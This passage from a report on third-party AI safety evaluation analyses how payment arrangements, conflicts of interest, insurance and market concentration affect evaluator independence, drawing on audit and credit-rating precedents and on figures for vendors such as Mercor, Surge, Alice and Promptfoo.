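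Random assignment and payment from a central fund removed the penalty for a harsh report, and the repeat measurements increased the penalty for a lenient one. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't show which mattered most. A government that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller improvement.

The motive to please a paying customer probably carries over to AI, as does the value of having somebody repeat a sample of the work. But several things made the reform easier in Gujarat:

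- There is a legal limit for particles and a standard way to measure them. Developers and evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe, so a second team that gets a different answer hasn't necessarily caught the first one cheating.
- Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms able to audit them. Only a handful of developers train the strongest models, and few evaluators are qualified to test them. If three evaluators share six developers, each developer will soon learn how to get on with all three.
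- The plants could not refuse an audit. Most access to AI models is voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could simply turn it away.

The Gujarat auditors also reported simple numbers to a regulator, whereas AI evaluators often publish under their own names, and other researchers can criticise their reasoning. That may make them more careful, but it helps less when the developer has redacted the evidence critics would need.

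### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies make judgments more like those of AI evaluators. Agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's estimate how likely a borrower is to default on a bond. Investors used to pay for these ratings. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974, so for a few years investors paid one agency while issuers paid the other.

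*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds during the 1970s. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as on bonds likely to bring in larger fees.

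This is fairly strong evidence that payment influenced ratings, because Moody's ratings of the same bonds provide a comparison, although the date of the change was not random. The evidence does not show that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974.

The evidence of inaccurate ratings is better for the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities made from bundles of loans and other debts. A leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger part of a CDO than its own main model justified. The CDOs that benefited most from these adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Agencies had models, published methods and reputations to protect, but they still had the discretion to add a favourable judgment at the end.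 An AI evaluator has at least as much discretion when it decides whether a result is "inconclusive".

An evaluator may do more accurate work when a competitor with a different source of income assesses the same company. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating that company too. A developer that already pays Accenture could therefore get more accurate work from Accenture by also giving METR access. In its letter, the Forum asks for something similar, with several organisations working inside each developer and free to say where they disagree.

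Unlike a rating agency, a careless AI evaluator may never be found out. Thousands of companies issue bonds, and some default every year, so investors eventually learn which agency was too generous. But if an AI model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an evaluator that calls it safe will look right 99% of the time.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a third party would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The commission published its study in 2012 but did not create the system, so issuers kept the right to choose who rated them.

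### Is METR a meaningful check?

METR takes no fees, so its critics focus on its social and institutional ties. The blogger SE Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR is not "meaningfully independent" of Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. SE Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw.

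SE Gyges also sees two financial ties. One is METR's free use of models. The other is less direct and involves Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Its main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the research organisation RAND, which gave METR $10 million. SE Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

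The third criticism is that METR has too few people. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. SE Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the top developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

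METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had finished. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless. An evaluator who knows the staff may learn more from them but also find it harder to accuse them of wrongdoing.

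METR's record is a better reply. Its criticisms of Anthropic's February and August risk reports were inconvenient for a developer about to go public. METR has also published several of its own conflicts of interest, although SE Gyges would like it to hire an accounting firm to review them publicly.

Some of the criticisms are stronger than others. Staff numbers matter less than they seem to, because auditors normally check samples and METR can choose which claims are worth examining. The RAND grant is only distantly connected to Anthropic, though $10 million is a large sum for an organisation of METR's size. Free access is a real benefit that developers could take away. The most serious objection is SE Gyges's point that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. But METR can still be useful without the power to stop a release, because much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's research comes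 from METR's reports.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum itself. Many of the forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given heavily to AI safety. The organisations also have people in common. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, and the head of a third group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

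Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", while SE Gyges worries that METR will be too gentle with Anthropic. These critics suspect evaluators of different faults, but evaluators could be both too alarmed about AI and too trusting of a company that builds it. If most evaluators share the same funders, friends and fears, embedding several in each developer will produce less disagreement than the Forum hopes for in its letter.

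### Other ways to pay

Each of the main ways to fund evaluation already exists in some form, though not always in AI.

| Source of money | Existing example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Apollo Research, Accenture | Developers can afford it | The developer can drop a harsh evaluator |
| Donations | METR | No fee to lose | Small and uncertain budgets |
| Industry pool | The AI Safety Fund, which developers helped to create | No single developer controls the money | The industry as a whole still does |
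| Public funding | UK AISI | The developer has no say in the budget | Political pressure and low pay |
| Insurers | Hartford Steam Boiler, which inspects what it insures | The insurer loses money if the inspection is wrong | Cover stops far below the cost of a catastrophe |

The case for direct payment is that evaluators do valuable work for some of the world's richest companies, and donors shouldn't have to subsidise it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for "fair market value" until a better system exists. Apollo refuses pay that depends on its results, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

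These rules are sensible. A ban on result-dependent pay prevents a bonus for a clean finding, but a customer disappointed by a harsh report can still hire someone else next time. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working for other kinds of clients. Epoch AI's *Support us*, for example, lists projects for xAI and Anthropic alongside work for a British government department and an investment firm.

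An evaluator funded by donations needs no fee from the developer, but its donors may have interests of their own. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. None came from the companies themselves, and as of November 2026 Transluce had done no paid evaluations. It allows them if both it and the developer disclose that the evaluation was paid for.

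More than a third of Transluce's income came from people who worked at two of the companies it might evaluate. Many of them probably own shares that would lose value after a very bad report. They may also be among the people most worried about AI and keen for someone to find its faults. Their money could make Transluce more lenient or more critical, so its disclosure is useful. Anthropic's planned share sale may make this problem more common, since some newly rich employees will want to give to AI safety groups.

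An industry pool would collect money from all the developers and have a separate body choose the evaluators. The closest thing in AI is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started in 2023 with more than $10 million. It gives research grants and does not assign auditors to particular models. If all the contributors to a voluntary pool dislike strict evaluators, they can also agree to cut its budget together, a weakness that a single contract doesn't have.

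Compulsory fees solve this problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many of America's largest banks, gets nearly all its money from fees on the banks it examines. As with Anthropic and Accenture, the examined company pays, but a bank can't choose its examiner or cancel the fee after a critical report. So who chooses the evaluator seems to matter more than who pays. A funding pool not required by law would provide only part of this benefit.

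Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models, according to Curi. That would cost little and would avoid the temptation to be lenient, but rivals would be tempted to be too harsh. Developers would also be very reluctant to show unreleased models to the companies they most want to beat.

Public funding already supports UK AISI and some of METR's work, and it can keep an evaluator going when donors lose interest. But a government that wants its country's AI companies to win may not welcome bad news about them. Public salaries also rarely match those at AI developers. Funding alone doesn't guarantee an evaluator access, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

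### Insurance

Insurers could create demand for honest audits because they lose money if an audit is wrong. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, insured boilers against explosions and sent its own inspectors to examine them. If an inspector passed a dangerous boiler and it exploded, the company had to pay for the damage. A fee from the boiler's owner or a donation doesn't create the same incentive to be accurate.

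AI insurance exists, mostly for smaller and more predictable losses. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and examines a system before covering it. AIUC links its certificate for AI agents to insurance. For example, a business that buys an AI agent for customer service can insure itself against false promises the agent makes to customers.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer wants $500 million of cover and an insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. Its expected claims are $10 million a year. If an audit and the repairs that follow it cut the chance to 1%, expected claims fall to $5 million, and the insurer could require the audit and still offer a lower premium. If the audit wrongly reported that improvement, the insurer would still expect $10 million of claims but would have set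 the premium for $5 million, so it has a good reason to pick a strict auditor.

An insurer has little financial reason to care about losses above the policy limit. If an accident cost $20 billion and the limit were $500 million, the insurer would pay only $500 million. Insurers also have very few past AI disasters on which to base premiums, and an insurer that demands stricter audits than its competitors may lose business to them.

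American nuclear law deals with part of this problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator must buy private insurance up to a set limit, and all the operators share the cost of an accident above that limit. A careless operator can cost its competitors money, so they have a reason to want strict inspections of one another. A similar rule for AI would need a law. The nuclear scheme also caps the industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers would still bear some of the cost of the worst accidents.

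## Size and structure of the vendor market

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how much AI developers spend on outside safety work. Companies that supply developers with training data of all kinds bill several billion dollars a year, mostly to a few customers. Other vendors sell security software to the many more businesses that use AI models. Market estimates often combine these two markets and include a lot of work unrelated to safety.

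### Two groups of customers

Developers mostly buy large custom projects. According to Contrary Research, Meta spent $150 million with Surge AI in 2024, and Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year.

Businesses that build products on a developer's model can often use standard testing software. Promptfoo, for example, gives away its basic program. Large customers pay for shared dashboards, support and more than 10,000 test requests a month, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

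A vendor in this second market can have many users and still be small. Promptfoo said in March 2026 that more than 350,000 programmers had used its software, but investors had valued the company at about $85.5 million in July 2025. Forbes estimated in September 2025 that Surge, which had far fewer customers, was worth $24 billion.

Some vendors, such as Alice, sell to both groups. Alice also helps online platforms such as TikTok and Amazon deal with harmful content, so its total sales are a poor measure of what AI developers pay it.

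### What the market estimates count

Contrary Research collected several estimates of the market for training data. The research firm Technavio estimates the market for red teaming in *AI Red Teaming Solutions Market Analysis, Size, and Forecast 2026-2030* (2026).

| Market | Estimated size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data labelling | $2.6 billion in 2026, about $7 billion by 2031 | Labels for AI of any kind |
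| Data labelling and collection | $3.8 billion in 2024, $17.1 billion by 2030 | Gathering the data as well as labelling it |
| Data services | $35 billion to $70 billion in 2026 | Whatever AI companies might spend on data |
| AI red teaming | About $3.2 billion in 2025 | Testing software and services for all kinds of organisation |

The 2026 estimate for labelling is lower than the 2024 estimate for labelling and collection, even though the market grew quickly in between, probably in large part because the 2024 estimate uses a broader definition. Both estimates look too low. By the summer of 2026, three data vendors, Mercor, Handshake and micro1, were together billing at a rate of about $3.5 billion a year, more than the $2.6 billion estimated for the whole labelling market.

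The $35 billion to $70 billion estimate is probably much too high. It starts with the roughly $700 billion that five large technology companies are spending on data centres and other long-term assets. It assumes that half of this goes to computing, and that companies spend another 10% to 20% of that amount on data. But these companies build data centres for many purposes besides training models, including renting them to customers, and the 10% to 20% figure comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data.

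Technavio expects the red-teaming market to grow by $6.69 billion between 2025 and 2030, or 25.1% a year, which implies a market of about $3.2 billion in 2025 and $9.9 billion in 2030. The companies it names include IBM, Microsoft and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, but not Alice, Gray Swan or Irregular, all of which test models for leading developers. The forecast therefore seems to cover mainly what ordinary businesses buy.

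None of these figures measures developers' safety spending. The data estimates combine spending on teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests with spending on teaching it to write better code. They also leave out most of what developers spend on safety internally, such as salaries and the computing power for classifiers. For example, OpenAI spent heavily on extra computing to monitor GPT-6 Astra more closely in August, but no vendor earned anything from it.

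### What vendors report

Figures for individual companies give a better idea of the market's size, but they measure different things. Most of the figures below come from Contrary Research.

| Vendor | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Revenue in 2024 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | Revenue in 2024 |
| Mercor | $2 billion | Annualised rate, June 2026 |
| Handshake | $1 billion | Annualised rate, 2026 |
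| micro1 | $500 million | Annualised rate, August 2026 |
| Turing | About $300 million | Annual recurring revenue |
| Invisible Technologies | $134 million | Revenue in 2024 |
| Alice | Nearly $100 million | Annual recurring revenue, August 2026 |

An annualised rate is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Mercor's rate of $2 billion means it billed about $167 million in June. Its sales for the first half of 2026 were $614 million, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. If every month had matched June, the total would have been about $1 billion. The annualised rate is useful for a company that is growing fast, but it holds only if customers keep ordering at the same pace, and developers' orders can stop suddenly.

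About two-thirds of this money goes to Mercor's contractors, so Mercor would keep roughly $670 million of each $2 billion. The full amount is the right figure for estimating customer spending, but the amount Mercor keeps is a better guide to what the company is worth.

In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The valuation is ten times Mercor's annualised sales in June, but about 30 times what it would keep from those sales after paying contractors. Sacra estimates that annualised sales had risen to $3 billion by the end of October, which would make the valuation a lower multiple of sales.

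Surge is harder to value because it has never taken outside investment and has published no revenue figure since 2024. Current comparisons with Mercor therefore use figures from different years.

Alice raised $140 million in August but did not disclose its valuation (Alice, 2026). *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) reported that Alice's chief executive told Bloomberg it was close to $1 billion, while the Israeli newspaper Calcalist put it at $700 million to $800 million. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* gave $800 million. The figures may differ because some include the new money and others don't, though none of the reports confirms this. A company worth $800 million before receiving $140 million would be worth $940 million afterwards, which is close to $1 billion.

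Alice also says that its AI business grew by more than 500% in two years. This doesn't show how much of Alice's revenue comes from AI, because the business could have grown from $5 million to over $30 million or from $15 million to over $90 million.

The share of the data vendors' revenue that comes from safety work is unknown. What Mercor has published is consistent with safety work making up 2% of its June revenue rate ($40 million a year) or 20% ($400 million a year). Surge offers red teaming but doesn't report those sales separately.

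### Depending on a few customers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from AI developers. The Information lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. Buyer concentration is how much a vendor's sales depend on a few customers.

A common way to measure it is to square each customer's percentage share of sales and add up the results. For a hypothetical vendor whose four customers provide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its sales, the sum is

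40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A vendor with a single customer would score 10,000, and one with ten equal customers would score 1,000. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to the largest customers, whose loss would hurt the vendor most.

Suppose this vendor bills $100 million a year, pays $67 million to contractors and spends $25 million on staff, offices and software, leaving a profit of $8 million. If its largest customer leaves, billing falls by 40% to $60 million and payments to contractors fall to about $40 million. The other costs stay at $25 million, at least for a while, so the vendor loses $5 million a year. It also depends more on its remaining customers, whose shares of sales rise to 50%, 33% and 17%, and its score rises to about 3,900.

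Surge may be less exposed than this. Meta's $150 million was 12.5% of Surge's 2024 revenue, so losing Meta would have hurt Surge but probably not ruined it. Surge lost OpenAI as a customer in 2025, but it has not said how much revenue that cost.

The score also doesn't measure the risk that several customers will cut their orders at once. If a new training method needs fewer human labels, every developer may adopt it within months. Income from ten equal-sized customers in the same industry is therefore less reliable than income from ten in different industries.

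### Bargaining power

Developers usually have more bargaining power than vendors. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns in 11 days what Mercor would bill in a year at its June rate. According to Contrary Research, most of Surge's customers also have contracts with its rivals and can move work to whichever vendor provides the best data. OpenAI was already buying from Mercor and Invisible Technologies when it dropped Surge. Invisible Technologies says it has trained models for more than 80% of the leading providers, which suggests that many developers use several vendors at once.

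Developers can also do the work themselves. The Canadian developer Cohere, an early customer of Surge, saw "big lifts" in its models' performance from Surge's data but still moved its labelling in-house in 2023. Meta relied heavily on AI-generated data for Llama 4.

A vendor is in a better position if it knows something its customers would struggle to learn. A large network of experts doesn't seem to be enough, because other companies can probably build one too. micro1, which recruits experts, had raised only $41.6 million by August 2026, yet its annualised sales rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months.

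Alice's archive of real attacks and harmful content would be harder to reproduce. Irregular's simulated networks may have a similar advantage, since a developer that changed vendors could no longer compare new models with older ones on the same test. Testers who already know a developer's safeguards also waste less time finding weaknesses the developer has fixed.

Surge has tried to strengthen its position by publishing benchmarks. OpenAI cited one of them when it released GPT-5.6, and Anthropic cited two in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Contrary Research argues that the company whose test exposes a weakness is the natural supplier of data to fix it. This helps Surge's sales, but it also gives the company a reason to design tests that make its data look necessary. The cited benchmarks cover documents and mathematics, but a safety benchmark from a company that also sells safety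 data would have the same conflict of interest.

### Takeovers by security companies

Established cybersecurity companies have bought many of the startups that test or protect businesses' AI systems. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight such deals in 18 months. The prices below are Forrester's, and the 2025 announcement dates come from Security Careers Help's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*.

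| Buyer | Startup | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | 2024 | About $500 million |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | $650 million |
| Tenable | Apex Security | May 2025 | About $105 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | About $250 million |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | September 2025 | $300 million to $350 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million |
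| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | About $300 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | $260 million |

These deals add up to roughly $2.5 billion, although several of the prices are approximate. Sources disagree even about the price of the largest, Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI. The *M&A Annual Review 2025* from Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised Palo Alto Networks on the purchase, puts it at $700 million.

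Forrester explains that the large security companies that bought startups wanted experts and working products quickly, and feared being the only one with nothing to sell for AI. The startups faced tight customer budgets and had trouble meeting different countries' rules on where a supplier must be based, and joining a large company solved both problems.

These purchases were fairly small for the buyers. According to *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (Curry, 2026), Palo Alto Networks spent $29 billion in a year on Protect AI and two other companies. Protect AI accounted for only about 2% of that total.

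The deals continued in 2026, with more emphasis on monitoring what AI agents do on employees' computers. Palo Alto Networks paid $400 million for Koi, which monitors connections to AI tools, and CrowdStrike spent around the same on Seraphic, a browser security company. Check Point bought three small Israeli startups. In May, Akamai agreed to pay about $205 million for LayerX, another browser security company, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). These products help businesses control their staff and agents, but most would be of little use to a developer that needs to know whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

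### What happens to the other customers

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its tools into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. The companies did not disclose the terms (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents*, 2026). The purchase worried some of Promptfoo's users because its software also tests products built on models from OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic and Google.

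In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the program open source and to continue supporting a wide range of models. Even if OpenAI later changes its mind, existing users have some protection because the basic program runs on their own computers and its licence lets anyone copy and modify it. Another company could take it over, but would have to keep adding new attacks, since the program would quickly become less useful without them.

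Businesses that pay Promptfoo to host the service have more reason to be careful, because their test results may show where products built on Claude or Gemini fail, which would be valuable to a competing developer. OpenAI's announcement includes no promise about these results. A customer could ask for one in its contract or run the service on its own computers, an option Promptfoo already sells to large organisations.

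Sacra expects some companies that use several developers' models to prefer neutral suppliers, such as Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security. Palo Alto Networks owns Protect AI, and Zscaler, another security company, announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025. Neither buyer competes with OpenAI or Anthropic in training frontier models, so Protect AI and SPLX can still be neutral between developers, though they are no longer independent.

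After a security company buys a startup, it is more likely to sell the startup's product only as part of a larger package. Forrester advises customers to ask whether the company will keep selling the product separately, at what price and with what level of support. Customers that already use the company's other products may be glad to have one fewer supplier, but others may have to pay for products they don't need.

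Alice's customers could face a milder version of this. SentinelOne invested in Alice's August round and already owns Prompt Security, which sells protection for AI systems to some of the same businesses. A minority stake gives much less influence than ownership would, but customers may still ask what information SentinelOne receives.

### Developers as competitors

Developers have started to sell security products. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, expected cyber-defence to become a major line of business for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI held a separate session on Astra's cybersecurity abilities on the day it launched the model. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the infrastructure company Modal, said his company had partly replaced expensive outside security consultants with frontier models. The co-founder of another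 startup said continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worthwhile, but no longer did.

The models mostly compete with ordinary security firms, because they look for flaws in a company's software. Frontier competes more directly with AI testing vendors. Once OpenAI builds Promptfoo's tests into the platform, a business that already makes its agents there will have less reason to buy another tool. The cloud companies Amazon and Microsoft also offer built-in jailbreak filters, and Nvidia maintains a free testing program called Garak. Vendors therefore have to offer something better than these basic tools, or at least much easier to use.

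A developer that sells both a model and its protection knows the model better than any outsider and can fix weaknesses at their source. But it may prefer not to tell customers that a competitor's model would be safer for their purpose. Dotan and colleagues also note the irony of buying protection from the companies whose models have made attacks easier.

Demand for the developers' own products may not last either. One founder said that many of the flaws these tools find are in older software. Spending could rise sharply while companies repair those systems and then fall. But The Information has reported a broader shift of security budgets from older products, made by companies such as Cisco and SentinelOne, to AI tools. That shift would give developers a longer-lasting opportunity.

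### Competition for staff

Vendors, developers and nonprofits all want the same small group of experienced testers. Alice employs more than 150 researchers, over four times METR's total staff. Private companies can offer shares that may become valuable, while METR relies on donors and has no shares to offer. Mercor's November funding round included an employee tender, which lets staff sell shares for cash before the company goes public.

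Nonprofits can offer benefits such as the freedom to publish and the chance to examine several developers, which probably attract some people who could earn more elsewhere. But every large funding round for a vendor probably makes it harder for nonprofits to hire, unless the vendor spends the money on training new testers.

Nonprofits such as METR also compete with vendors for work. A vendor can't easily sell an assessment that METR will do without a fee. But METR is too small to take much business away, and it doesn't offer the routine red teaming or labelled data that bring vendors most of their income.

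### Will vendors remain independent?

Sales and investment suggest that the market will keep growing. Mercor told investors that it expected annualised sales of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, according to 茄子, and Sacra estimates that it had passed that level by October. Investors have continued to back new AI security companies despite the takeovers. Alspach (2026) reported in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* that Straiker, which tests and monitors agents, raised $64 million in June. Reco, which helps businesses control their use of AI agents, raised $30 million in February.

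Some of these investors may be hoping for another takeover, so their money is only weak evidence that the startups will remain independent. Even resellers of security products are unsure which startups will last. A vice president at one reseller, Presidio, told Alspach that the firm was trying to work out which early-stage companies it could build a business with.

Mercor wants to depend less on model makers. Foody says the company now offers businesses the evaluation and training methods it built for frontier labs. Its investor documents list Citi as a customer. Mercor predicts that it will sell more to AI startups and large companies than to model makers by 2028, and that model makers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

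This forecast is ambitious. If 91% of the June rate came from model makers, they were paying about $1.8 billion a year and everyone else about $180 million. If model makers' spending stayed level, everyone else would have to spend more than $3.6 billion to meet the forecast, about 20 times as much as in June. Mercor could also meet it if model makers spent less, but that would be much worse for the company.

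Mercor also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, to rise from 33% in the second quarter to 56% by 2030. It probably can't get there by selling experts' time alone, because most of that revenue goes to the contractors. Simulated workplaces for training agents are more promising, since a vendor can build one and sell it to several customers. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Foody had personally invested in Deeptune three months before the deal closed, and told Lazarus that a possible acquisition was his main reason for investing.

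Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a single year, so demand could be very large. But building them takes different skills from recruiting experts, and newer, specialised companies are already selling them. One of these companies, Prime Intellect, reported more than $100 million in annualised revenue in July. A developer with good programmers could also build its own environments.

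Larger products will probably continue to absorb the security tools that ordinary businesses buy. Customers prefer fewer suppliers, and security companies can sell an extra feature to businesses they already serve. Data vendors are harder to absorb because a developer that buys one risks driving away the vendor's other customers, as Meta did with Scale AI. Data vendors are more likely to lose work gradually, as developers generate more data with AI and hire more experts directly.

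Developers can't bring outside testing in-house in the same way, because much of its value comes from the tester's independence. OpenAI can use Promptfoo's tools to find more flaws in its own products, but it can no longer present Promptfoo's results as an outside opinion. Demand for such opinions may last, but it might support only a few small firms. Alice works with eight of the ten leading developers by its own count, yet its annual recurring revenue is less than $100 million, including sales to online platforms and other businesses.
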